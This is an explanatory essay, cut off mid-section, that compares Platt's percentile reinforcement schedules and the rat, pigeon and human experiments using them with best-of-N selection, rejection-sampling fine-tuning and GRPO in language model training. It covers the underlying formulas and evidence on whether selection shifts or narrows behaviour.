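# Percentile reinforcement schedules and what selecting top samples teaches a learner

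## What a percentile schedule is and how it compares with best-of-N selection

A percentile schedule rewards a response only when it beats a fixed share of the learner's own recent responses, say six in ten. The standard therefore moves as the learner changes. If a rat starts holding a lever down longer, the hold required to earn food gets longer too. Platt (1973) introduced these schedules in *Percentile Reinforcement*, and experimenters have since used them to study how rewards change behaviour in pigeons, rats and people.

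Engineers who train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do something similar. They have the model write many answers to one question, score them all, and train the model on those that score best. An answer is selected if it scores higher than the model's other answers, regardless of its absolute quality. A learner trained this way may shift its behaviour as a whole towards what gets selected, narrow it to a few successful forms, or even, under some rules, learn to vary it. Psychologists were running experiments on these possibilities long before language models existed.

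### Reinforcement, extinction and shaping

Reinforcement is a consequence, such as food, that makes the response it follows more likely. Extinction means withholding reinforcement from a response that used to produce it, and also the resulting decline in that response. In shaping, a trainer combines the two by reinforcing responses that come closer and closer to a goal and no longer reinforcing the cruder ones.

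Before the experiment in *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) used hand shaping to teach thirty rats to press levers. At first, a dispenser dropped pellets at random moments, about every 30 seconds, whatever the rat was doing. Next, the rats got pellets for approaching and touching either of two levers, and then only for pressing one. Once a rat had earned 50 pellets, a green light came on above one lever, chosen at random on each trial, and presses on the other lever earned nothing. By then most rats had a favourite lever and needed extra coaxing to leave it. After another 100 presses, they moved quickly between the two. At each step, the experimenters stopped rewarding something that had earned food a little earlier, such as touching a lever without pressing it.

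Psychologists call learning from consequences operant conditioning. In operant conditioning the food arrives only if the animal acts, whereas in the classical conditioning that Pavlov studied it arrives whatever the animal does, as *a primer on operant conditioning* explains. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* traces the idea that operant conditioning is a form of selection to Edward Thorndike, whose cats learned to escape from puzzle boxes for a bit of fish, and to B. F. Skinner, who spoke of "selection by reinforcement". Both men thought that the connection between response and reward did the selecting, and that the animal didn't need to understand why one act worked and another failed.

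In shaping by hand, the trainer has to judge when to raise the requirement. If it rises too quickly, the animal gets no food and has little reason to continue. If it rises too slowly, the trainer keeps rewarding behaviour that the animal has already mastered. Galbicka's *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994) recommended percentile schedules partly because they set the requirement by a rule, so that different trainers treat different learners alike, while still basing it on what each learner can do.

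### The problem Platt set out to solve

Platt also wanted a rule because the older methods left contact with reinforcement and the selectiveness of the criterion (the value a response must exceed) "inextricably confounded". Suppose a rat earns a pellet for every lever press that lasts at least one second. At first one press in ten lasts that long, and after some weeks of training eight in ten do. The criterion has not changed, but the rat now gets eight times as many pellets per press. If its behaviour then changes again, perhaps by settling into a routine, nobody can tell whether the criterion or the richer supply of food is responsible. The same criterion is also lenient for a rat that starts with long presses and harsh for one that starts with short ones. Raising it by hand changes the strictness and the food supply together.

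Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, a doctoral thesis that Platt supervised, describes how this problem spoils experiments. Researchers had tried to measure how much it matters that food depends on behaviour by varying the probability of a reward after a response and the probability of a reward after no response. But an animal that responds on every trial never experiences the second probability, so two conditions that differ only in that probability are identical to the animal. Scott's solution was to reward some measurable property of the response, such as its duration or location, because a percentile schedule can hold constant the probability that a response meets a criterion on that property.

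Platt's solution was to fix the share of responses that earn food and adjust the criterion to maintain that share. Galbicka and colleagues applied this to rats that pressed a left lever as often as they liked and then ended the trial with one press on the right lever. During the baseline, a third of trials earned food, regardless of the number of left presses. The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses and gave food for the third of runs that came closest to it. The average run grew from about three presses to about ten, so the rats worked harder for each pellet. A higher chance of food cannot explain the change, because the chance per trial was 0.33 before and after the switch.

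### The rule and where it comes from

A percentile schedule has two settings, w and m. The first is the share of responses that the schedule is meant to reinforce, and the second is the number of recent responses with which the current one is compared. The experimenter uses w and m to calculate k, the number of those recent responses that the current one must beat to be reinforced.

Put the new response together with the m earlier ones and rank all m + 1 from lowest to highest. If they are independent draws from the same distribution, and no two are equal, the new response is no more likely to hold one rank than another. Each rank from 1 to m + 1 has probability 1/(m + 1). The chance that the new response falls among the lowest k ranks is therefore k/(m + 1), and the chance that it falls above them is 1 − k/(m + 1). Setting this last quantity equal to w and solving for k gives

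k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and the schedule reinforces the new response if it exceeds at least k of the last m.

The argument uses only ranks, so the result holds whether the response distribution is a bell curve or lopsided. Scott gives a second explanation. The m past values divide the scale into m + 1 gaps, counting the open-ended one at each end, and each gap holds on average 1/(m + 1) of the response distribution. A response that is above k past values has k of those gaps below it.

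Take m = 19 and w = 0.4. Then k = 20 × 0.6 = 12, so a press earns food if it outlasts at least 12 of the previous 19. The number of earlier presses that it outlasts can be anything from 0 to 19, which makes twenty equally likely cases, and eight of them (12 to 19) meet the requirement. Eight in twenty is 0.4, as intended. If the twelfth-shortest of the last 19 presses took 0.8 seconds, the rat must now beat 0.8 seconds. If a month later the twelfth-shortest takes 1.4 seconds, it must beat 1.4, and it still gets food for about four presses in ten. (A real animal's successive responses are only roughly independent, though Platt thought the departures harmless for moderate values of m.)

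The choice of m, the number of past values stored, is a compromise. An experimenter can locate percentiles only in steps of 100/(m + 1), so a very small m makes the criterion coarse, but a very large m retains responses that no longer resemble what the animal does. Galbicka and colleagues stored 24 trials, which gave them steps of four percentage points and meant that the stored values were completely replaced about four times in a session of 100 trials.

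Three practical problems remain.

- **Ties.** A count of presses is a whole number, so a new run often equals several old ones and has no definite rank. One remedy is to add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every count, which breaks the ties without otherwise disturbing the order. Galbicka and colleagues instead let a run that needed its ties to reach k pass with probability w. Even a rat that made the same run every time would thus have earned food on a third of its trials.
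- **Fractional k.** With m = 20 and w = 0.4 the formula gives k = 12.6, and no response can beat 12.6 others. The experimenter can round, as Galbicka and colleagues did, or use chance: a response that beats 13 or more passes, one that beats 11 or fewer fails, and one that beats exactly 12 passes with probability 0.4. The overall chance then works out at (8 + 0.4)/21, which is exactly 0.4.
- **The first trials of a session.** At the start of a day there are no m responses to look back on. An experimenter can carry over the last m from the previous session, or use the first m from that session on the theory that beginnings resemble beginnings. Another way is to pretend that the animal has already made m responses of some standard size. Or the memory can start empty and grow, with the first response earning food for free.

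The schedule works for any property by which responses can be ranked, including force, duration, position and how rarely the response has occurred recently. A goal in the middle of the scale, like the 12 presses above, requires a targeted version. This version compares a response only with earlier ones on the same side of the target and reinforces it if it is closer to the target than enough of them.

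### How language models produce and select answers

A language model writes an answer one fragment of text at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next fragment and picking one according to those probabilities. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. A sample is one answer drawn from the policy. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, as two lever presses do.

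Selecting the best answers requires a score for each one, which can come from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a separate network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer. A verifier is a program that checks an answer directly, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. Reward models give graded scores, but verifiers often mark answers only as right or wrong, so many answers tie.

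Best-of-N means drawing N answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The user gets a better answer, but the model itself does not change, as Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes the selection permanent. Engineers draw several answers to each of many prompts, score them, and train the model to imitate only the ones that passed. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The result also depends on whether answers are compared within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four answers each. Selecting the best answer to each prompt keeps five of the 20 answers. Selecting the five highest-scoring answers overall keeps the same number, but includes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer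 scored only 0.6. The pooled method therefore favours prompts on which the model already scores well.

Group-relative training, usually known as GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It too draws a group of G answers to one prompt, but it uses all of them. Each answer i with reward rᵢ receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

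Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, with a cap on the size of each update. Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Under a percentile schedule, by contrast, a learner whose responses are all equal still receives its share of rewards, as the treatment of ties showed.

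Two measures show how such training changes the range of a model's answers. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is zero if one output has all the probability, and three bits if eight outputs share it equally. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. (This k is unrelated to the k in the percentile rule.) If a model solves a problem one time in ten, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

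### Where the two kinds of selection meet and where they part

A percentile schedule is strictest when a response must beat all of the previous m responses. Then k = m, and the formula gives w = 1/(m + 1). Best-of-N selection with N = m + 1 draws N answers from a policy and keeps the best. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so each is kept with probability 1/N, which is also 1/(m + 1). For example, a lever press that must last longer than the previous 19 and an answer in a best-of-20 draw each have a 1 in 20 chance of success. Less strict schedules correspond to keeping the top K of N answers, with w = K/N.

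By this measure, selection is stricter for language models than it was for the rats in Galbicka and colleagues' study. Keeping one answer out of 10 to 30 gives a w between about 0.03 and 0.10, while the rats earned food on a third of their trials.

The strict percentile rule and best-of-20 give the same chance of winning, but the wins are spaced differently. Best-of-20 picks exactly one winner from each set of 20. Under the percentile rule, an unusually long press stays in the memory for the next 19 trials, and the rat earns no more food until it makes a longer press or that one drops out. But a rat whose presses keep getting longer earns food every time.

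Some of the filters that engineers apply to language models use a fixed criterion rather than a percentile rule. For example, they may draw ten answers per problem and keep every one that a verifier passes. Platt's problem then returns, because the amount of reinforcement grows with skill. When a tenth of the model's answers are correct, this filter keeps an average of one training example per problem, and when eight tenths are correct, it keeps eight. If the model's answers become more alike at that stage, an experimenter faces the same puzzle as with the well-fed rat. GRPO with a right-or-wrong verifier lies between a fixed criterion and a percentile rule. The share of answers that count as good rises with skill, but the size of each reward shrinks. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when p is 0.1 and a third when p is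 0.9.

The table sets out the main differences. "Weights" are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

| | Percentile schedule with an animal | Selection among a language model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What a response has to beat | The animal's own last m responses, made one after another | Other answers from the same policy, drawn in parallel |
| What happens to the losers | They earn nothing, and extinction weakens them | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards them; GRPO lowers their probability |
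| Cost of responding | Effort, hunger and fatigue all affect behaviour | None for the model |
| When learning happens | Continuously, after every response | During training; afterwards the weights stay frozen |

The equal-ranks argument fits language models better than animals, because samples that a fixed policy produces in parallel are independent. For those samples it holds exactly, provided there are no ties. Effort also makes the animal evidence harder to interpret, since it can limit a pigeon's improvement but not a language model's. When a pigeon stops improving, the cause may be the selection rule, or the pecking may have become too much work for the grain on offer.

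Several writers have compared operant conditioning with the training of AI systems. In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, Crair (2025) traces the history from Skinner's pigeons to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the computer scientists who founded modern reinforcement learning. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate and looked for ideas in the animal literature. He told Crair that reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning", an older name for operant conditioning.

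*Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that current reinforcement learning is closer to evolution than to animal learning, because it needs vast amounts of experience where an animal may need only a few trials. This objection counts against using the comparison to predict how fast a learner will learn. It matters less for predicting the direction in which selection pushes behaviour, since evolution also works by keeping what does best.

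*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist who has spent twenty years training rats and mice, offers the most practical comparison. It looks for animal-training methods that could help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It proposes, for example, that trainers start early, mark the exact point in a chain of reasoning where the model went wrong, and let the model retry a prompt straight after a bad answer. Shaping appears only in a list of techniques that the author left out because they were either already widely used or less promising. The essay also warns about extinction, giving the example of a puppy that has learned not to jump up at people but will start again if nobody at home enforces the lesson. The author first assumed that released models keep updating their weights in response to each user. After readers pointed out that this was not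 common practice, the author revised the essay to make the warning conditional on such updating.

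## The view that selection moves the learner's whole range of responses

Platt, Galbicka and their colleagues argued that rewarding a learner's better responses will shift the whole range of its responses. A rat's lever presses, for example, vary in duration, so some always last longer than its average. Suppose the durations follow a bell curve and a percentile schedule reinforces the longest third. Those presses average about 1.1 standard deviations above the rat's mean. If food makes presses like them more likely, the mean rises, and later presses vary around the new mean. Durations that were rare become common, and a few presses last longer than any the rat made before. The criterion rises too, so a third of presses still earn food and the process can repeat.

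The argument assumes that the learner's responses keep varying after their average shifts. A rat that only repeated presses it had already made could raise its average no higher than its previous best.

### Rats that worked harder for the same food

The best-documented test is a run-length experiment by Galbicka and colleagues. Throughout the experiment, a third of the rats' runs of left-lever presses earned food, at first regardless of length and later for coming closest to 12 presses. The average run lengthened from about three presses to just over ten in about 20 sessions of up to 100 trials each, and 29 of the 30 rats came to make runs near the target.

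Shorter runs would have required fewer presses per pellet. With food on a third of trials, a rat that pressed the left lever once per trial would have made three left presses for each pellet. The average rat made about nine at the start and about thirty at the end. Longer runs also took more time. Most rats pressed faster, but seldom fast enough to compensate, and they typically finished about half as many trials per minute as before and earned about half as many pellets.

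These figures count against molar theories, which explain behaviour by totals over long periods, such as pellets per minute or presses per pellet. Under these theories, a rat should settle on the pattern that brings the most food for the least work, which here is the shortest possible run. A defender could attribute some runs longer than one press to the variability that occasional food produces, but this would not explain why long runs became normal only in the second phase. Food was equally occasional in both phases, and the experimenters changed only which runs earned it.

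Galbicka and colleagues looked for the explanation in single trials. If a rat's last 24 runs were all one press long, another run of one ties with them and earns food a third of the time, while a run of two beats them and always earns food. Once the last 24 runs are all two presses long, a run of two earns food only a third of the time, and the rat needs a run of three to be certain of it. In the researchers' account, a run one press longer always gives the rat a better chance of food, although its overall share of food never rises.

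For its first 15 sessions under the new rule, one rat made almost all its runs single presses and earned food at a high and steady rate. Then its runs began to lengthen, and as they approached the target, its pellets per minute fell by almost two thirds. Only one rat ended up as molar theories predict, with short runs and plentiful food, and before that its runs had lengthened to about 12 presses, shortened, and lengthened again. Including earlier studies, the group had by then trained more than a hundred rats this way, with similar results.

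The experiment is better evidence for drift, the sustained movement of the average, than for wholly new behaviour, because some rats had already made a few runs of eight or more presses during the baseline. For them, the schedule may only have made a rare response common. Variation in baseline runs seemed to help at the start. Among the 26 rats that reached half the target within 30 sessions, those whose baseline runs varied more tended to get there sooner, with a correlation of about −0.5. This variation did not reliably predict how soon a rat would reach three quarters of the target.

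After a run of eight to 16 presses that earned food, the next run was more often shorter, and after one that earned nothing it was more often longer, so the rats were not simply repeating the runs that had earned food. Galbicka and colleagues suggest that food mainly strengthened the act just before it, the right-lever press that ended the run. That would also help explain why the average run length did not reach 12. Chance may account for part of the pattern, though, because late in training the runs that earned food were mostly longer than the rat's average, and the next run would probably have been shorter anyway.

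### How tightly food has to follow the criterion

If shaping depends on the link between single responses and food, weakening that link should weaken shaping even when the amount of food stays the same. Platt and his co-workers tested this with a joystick hung from the ceiling of a rat's chamber, which the rat could push in any direction with about the same effort. When Davis and Platt (1983), in *Contiguity and contingency in the acquisition and maintenance of an operant*, gave food immediately after pushes regardless of their direction, the pushes stayed scattered and showed no progressive change. When they gave food only for the pushes closest to a chosen direction, as Scott describes, the rats soon concentrated on that direction.

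Scott then measured the link with the phi coefficient. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here whether a response met the criterion and whether food followed. Let u be the chance of food after a response that meets the criterion, v the chance after one that misses it, and w the share of responses that meet it. The overall chance of food is z = uw + v(1 − w), and

φ = (u − v) × √( w(1 − w) / (z(1 − z)) )

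Phi is 1 when food follows every response that meets the criterion and no others. It is 0 when food is equally likely whether or not a response meets the criterion. Suppose a fifth of responses meet the criterion, and all of those earn food, as do a fifth of the rest. Then w = 0.2, u = 1, v = 0.2 and z = 0.36, so phi is 0.8 × 0.4/0.48, or about 0.67. Scott could set phi in advance because a percentile schedule fixes w.

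In Scott's first experiment, forty rats got food for a fifth of their pushes. On some trials the food went to the fifth of pushes closest to a target direction, and on the others it came at random. The share of trials on which food depended on direction, which in this design equals phi, ranged from 0 to 1 across six groups. Scott scored each rat's pushes on a scale from −1 (all exactly opposite to the target) to 1 (all exactly towards it), with 0 meaning no tendency towards it. After 34 sessions, the groups with a phi of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 0.58, 0.82 and 0.87 respectively. The rats with a phi of 0 showed no systematic change.

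A second experiment, with 24 rats, separated phi from the amount of food.

| Share of pushes that met the criterion | Chance of food for those pushes | Share of all pushes that earned food | Phi | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.87 |

Halving phi while keeping the amount of food the same made the rats clearly less accurate. Giving them two and a half times as much food at the same phi made no significant difference. This is hard to explain if only the overall rate of reward matters.

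In the third experiment, Scott gave food for every push that met the criterion and also, with varying probability, for pushes that missed. When 60% of the misses earned food, phi fell to 0.34 and the final score to 0.37. But when 20% of the misses earned food, as in the worked example, the score was still 0.85, even though about 44% of the pellets followed misses. Shaping apparently tolerates many mistaken rewards, as long as good responses remain much more likely to be rewarded. A language model trained with a verifier that makes random mistakes is in a similar position, because the verifier raises v when it passes bad answers and lowers u when it fails good ones.

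After Scott excluded two unusual rats, the square root of phi accounted for 93% of the differences between group scores across the three experiments. In *Response-reinforcer contingency and spatially defined operants*, Galbicka and Platt (1989) later put pigeons in a ring of 72 keys and arranged phi values of 0.33, 0.58 and 0.82, reaching each value with four different combinations of probabilities. Three of the four gave nearly the same performance at each phi. The fourth produced more accurate pecking at low phi than the others, so phi does not fully describe what happens from trial to trial.

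The joystick experiments are also weaker evidence for drift than the run-length experiment, because pushes that start scattered around a circle can gather at a target only by narrowing. They worked only when food was reasonably frequent, since rats in Scott's pilot work stopped responding when fewer than about 15% of pushes earned food. Engineers who keep one answer in 20 go well below that level, but a language model does not stop producing answers when few of them are kept.

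### People who had to beat their own recent record

Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, used a similar rule to change how people reach. Twenty young adults sat with one arm in a robotic support, under a screen that hid it, and reached for a target 10 centimetres ahead. After 40 ordinary trials, the experimenters counted a reach as a success only if it was rotated further to one side than the average of the person's last ten. This criterion stopped rising at 15 degrees. Participants' only information about their aim came from the target, which turned green after a success and disappeared after a failure.

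Over 320 trials, the group's average reach moved into the final reward zone, centred on 15 degrees. When the experimenters then withheld all feedback for 100 trials, people largely kept the new direction. Another group of twenty got the same yes-or-no feedback, but their criterion moved by one degree every 20 trials regardless of how they performed. They learned more slowly at first but also ended up in the reward zone.

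Learners whose behaviour isn't changing should beat their own average about half the time. The young adults did so on 76% of trials, probably because their reaches kept shifting and the average lagged behind.

Twelve people with degeneration of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, did less well on the same task. They succeeded on 57% of trials, compared with 73% for twelve healthy people of similar age. Their reaches moved in the right direction but on average did not get as far as the final zone. What they did learn, they retained. To explain the difference, Therrien and colleagues modelled each reach as the sum of three parts:

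reach = current aim + exploration + motor noise

Exploration is variation that the person is aware of and can repeat, while motor noise is variation that the person is unaware of and cannot repeat. The aim shifts after a success by the amount of exploration on that trial, and it does not change after a failure. Suppose a reach lands three degrees beyond the current aim and succeeds. If all three degrees were exploration, the aim moves by three degrees. If only one degree was exploration and two were noise, the aim moves by one degree, and the two degrees of noise are lost even though they helped earn the reward.

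When they fitted this model to each person's reaches, they found that the patients explored about as much as healthy people of their age but had more motor noise. The model reproduced the data acceptably for 30 of 34 people. In *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals* (2018), the same researchers then tested the explanation directly by adding artificial noise to healthy people's reaches, and found that it impaired learning.

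In the model, a learner can also leave its old range. Suppose a person aims straight ahead and explores with a standard deviation of two degrees, without any noise. A reach of 15 degrees is seven and a half standard deviations away, and on a bell curve would occur about once in thirty trillion attempts. But reaches of two or three degrees are common, and each rewarded one moves the aim. Once the aim is at 12 degrees, a reach of 15 is not unusual. How far selection moves a learner therefore depends both on how strict the criterion is and on how much of the variation the learner can reproduce.

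Walking trials have applied percentile rules to daily life, with more mixed results. Adams, Sallis and colleagues (2013), in *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults*, gave pedometers to 20 inactive, overweight adults for six months. Half had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day, and the other half got a new goal each day, set at the 60th percentile of their step counts from the last nine days. For someone whose nine counts ranged from 1,000 to 11,000 steps, the next goal was the sixth-lowest count, 5,700. In the notation of percentile schedules, m = 9, w = 0.4 and k = 6.

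After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the people with percentile goals increased their walking by 2,728 steps a day and those with the fixed goal by 1,598. The percentile group met its goals on 58% of days, well above the 40% expected under the rule if behaviour doesn't change. Unlike a rat, a person with a pedometer can see the criterion and keep walking until the count passes it. Adams and colleagues noticed that daily totals became much less variable as they rose for several participants in the percentile group.

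The trial can't establish that the percentile rule caused the difference. People with percentile goals also got praise and a dollar for each goal they met, while the others got monthly payments for uploading their data. The two groups reached 10,000 steps equally often, on 22% to 23% of days.

*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (2017), a later trial, tested goals and payments separately. For about four months, 96 adults received either percentile goals or a fixed goal of 10,000 steps, with either immediate or delayed rewards. Average walking rose by 2,149 steps a day with percentile goals and by 2,630 with the fixed goal, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the initial jump, walking declined in both groups, although the designers of the percentile rule had hoped for a steady rise. The decline was slower with percentile goals, at about 8 steps each day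 compared with about 18 for the fixed goal, and by day 110 the percentile group was ahead by about 1,030 steps.

The largest trial, WalkIT Arizona, followed 512 adults for a year and counted minutes of brisk activity. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) reports that the odds of a person doing any such activity on a given day rose 2.3-fold with percentile goals and 1.7-fold with fixed ones. Daily minutes rose by 16.5 with immediate rewards and by 9.9 with delayed ones. The group with both percentile goals and immediate rewards also gained 16.5 minutes, the same as the average for everyone with immediate rewards, although Adams, who led the trial, told ASU News that this group "did the best" (*Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity*, 2022). Percentile goals seem to have got more people moving on more days, without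 adding to the minutes of those who had immediate rewards.

### How best-of-N selection moves a language model's answers

For best-of-N selection, anyone can calculate the shift exactly. Let f be the density of scores under the original policy, meaning how common each score is, and let F be the share of answers that score lower. Assume that no two answers tie. For the winner to have a particular score, one of the N answers must have it, and there are N candidates for that role. The other N − 1 must all score lower, each with probability F. The density of the winning score is therefore

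N × F^(N−1) × f

With N = m + 1, the formula also describes the presses that earn food under the strictest percentile schedule. A press lasts longer than all of the previous m with probability F^m, and dividing this by the overall success rate of 1/(m + 1) gives the same expression. The selection is therefore the same for the rat and the model, even if they learn from it differently.

With N = 16, the best possible answer is 16 times as common among the winners as in the original output. A median answer is about 2,000 times rarer, and every answer below the 83rd percentile becomes less common. The top sixteenth of the original answers makes up 64% of the winners. If scores follow a bell curve, the mean score rises by about 1.8 standard deviations.

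Researchers often summarise such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take each winning answer, work out how many times more common it has become, take the logarithm, and average over all the winners. Here the factor is N × F^(N−1), so the average is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log F. Among best-of-N winners log F averages −1/N, which gives

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

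For N = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means a typical winner has become roughly six times as common as it was. The divergence is 3.17 nats with N = 64 and 4.55 with N = 256, so even a fourfold increase in sampling adds less than 1.4 nats.

Ties reduce the shift. If a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong, and the model is right one time in ten, best-of-16 returns a correct answer 81% of the time. But all correct answers get the same mark, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others, and the divergence is only 1.42 nats.

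The formula multiplies existing frequencies, so an answer the policy never gives keeps a frequency of zero, however large N is. (Strictly, a language model gives almost any string of text some probability, but often one too small to matter.) To give answers outside its old range, the model has to learn something from the winning answers that carries over to others, much as a person's reaches come to vary around a new aim.

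Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model gains from training on its own correct answers. They used RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, a verifier checked them, and the model learned to imitate the correct ones. The next round started from the updated model. They also tested RAFT++, a variant that corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits the size of each update. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO, which learns from both right and wrong answers.

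The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on three mathematics benchmarks, for two small open models from 2024.

| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 13.1 | 25.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |

The Qwen model's score more than doubled when it imitated its own successes, and with the improved version of RAFT it did almost as well as with GRPO. Plain RAFT also came close to PPO, an older and more complex reinforcement learning method, which scored 52.5 on the same model. Xiong and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 16 attempts at every test problem, so the scores measure its typical answer, not its best. The typical answer improved a great deal, as the view that selection moves the whole range predicts, and it did so on benchmark problems that had played no part in the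 selection.

It is harder to tell whether the models could now solve problems that had been out of their reach. The original Qwen model got 23.6% of answers right. Someone who drew four answers per problem from it and always picked a correct one if there was one could have scored as much as 66%. The trained model's 56% could therefore come from more often giving correct answers that the original could already produce. RAFT learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy under RAFT, which left less variety among the answers to select from.

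## The view that selection mainly narrows behaviour

The case for drift depends on the learner continuing to vary after its average has moved. The opposing view is that reward gradually removes this variation. The learner's most frequent responses receive most of the rewards, so it makes them even more often, until it does little else.

Selected responses are also more alike than the responses they come from. If the durations of a rat's lever presses follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the longest third is 0.53 times that of all its presses. For the winners of best-of-16 selection, the ratio is about 0.54. A learner that copied its selected responses without adding variation would lose nearly half its spread in one round.

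Whether narrowing matters depends on which behaviour disappears. Suppose a language model sometimes solves a geometry problem with coordinates, sometimes solves it with similar triangles, and sometimes gets it wrong. Training may remove the wrong answers, which is what engineers want. It may remove the solutions that use similar triangles, leaving fewer kinds of correct answer. Or it may keep both methods but make the model word each of them the same way every time. Any of these changes makes the answers more alike, so a single diversity score doesn't show which one occurred.

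### Rats and pigeons that settled on one form

In an experiment that Santillán and Escobar (2016) call a classic, Antonitis (1951) gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 centimetres long. With continued training, the rats confined their pokes to one or a few places. When Antonitis stopped the food, the pokes spread out again. Every position had earned food during training, so the rats had narrowed their behaviour by using fewer of the responses that worked, not by eliminating errors.

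Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons a task with two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights, with the top left light on. Pecking one key moved the light down a row, and pecking the other moved it across a column. Four pecks on each key, in any of the 70 possible orders, brought the light to the bottom right corner and earned food. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Each pigeon still developed one dominant sequence. Most pecked one key four times and then the other four times.

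Scarcer food made little difference to how often pigeons repeated one sequence. In *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons* (1982), Schwartz fed some pigeons only for every fourth correct sequence, or for the first one completed after two minutes. Each bird's most common sequence still made up more than 80% of all its sequences.

Schwartz then tried to discourage repetition. In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), a correct sequence earned food only if it differed from the one before. A bird could have earned food every time by alternating between two sequences, and Schwartz trained the birds to do this before the second of two experiments. Even so, no bird produced more than a few sequences or obtained more than half of the available food. Schwartz suggested that food both pleases an animal and informs it, and that the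 pleasure makes it repeat a rewarded response even when it gets less food by doing so.

The rule about fifth pecks weakens this evidence. A bird that chose each of eight pecks at random would complete a correct sequence only 70 times in 256, or 27% of the time, whereas a reliable routine would always succeed. So some of the narrowing came from eliminating errors. When other experimenters later dropped the penalty, pigeons learned to vary their sequences. The favourite routine also needed only one change of key, so saving effort probably played a part, and effort does not constrain a language model.

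The pigeons could still produce other sequences. When Schwartz withheld food in the 1980 study, their sequences became much more varied.

### Larger and likelier rewards

Reward can also reduce variation within a single act. Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011), in *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, had six pigeons peck coloured discs on a touchscreen. Each peck had a one-in-five chance of ending the trial, and the disc's colour determined how likely food was to follow and for how long. Four colours led to food on either 12.5% or 4.4% of trials, for either 2.8 or 25.2 seconds. A fifth colour always led to 2.8 seconds of food. The researchers analysed the last 143 of 163 hour-long sessions.

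When food was both unlikely and brief, the horizontal positions of the pecks had a standard deviation of 57.2 screen units. In the other three combinations of chance and duration, it averaged 41.2. Peck timing also varied more when food was unlikely and brief, with a standard deviation of 0.45 against 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. The larger reward reduced variation only when food was unlikely. It made no difference when the chance of food was 12.5%, and neither did raising the chance of a small reward from 12.5% to 100%. The average position of the pecks was about the same for every colour, so behaviour narrowed here without shifting.

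In a second experiment, a four-second delay before the food raised the horizontal spread from 46 to about 80 units when food was relatively likely, without changing how much food the birds received per trial. Leising, Ruprecht and Stahlman (2014), in *Modulation of Variation by Response-Reward Spatial Proximity*, found that rats also responded more variably when food was less likely. Moving the lever farther from the food, however, made the timing of presses more variable but not their duration.

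These two studies measured the position, timing and duration of one act, which are closer to a model's wording than to its choice of method. A peck anywhere on the disc had the same chance of earning food, so neither study selected among responses. Stahlman and Blaisdell think that animals explore more when they expect less reward. That explanation does not apply to best-of-N selection, where all the answers come from the same policy whether engineers keep one in three or one in thirty.

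### How a correct answer can disappear by chance

A language model can lose a correct answer even if the selection rule doesn't penalize it. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, using a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. Engineers draw eight answers and train the model to imitate all of them, since all are correct. The chance that none of the eight uses the rare method is 0.9⁸, or 43%. When that happens, training raises the probability of the common method and lowers that of the rare one, because the two must add up to one.

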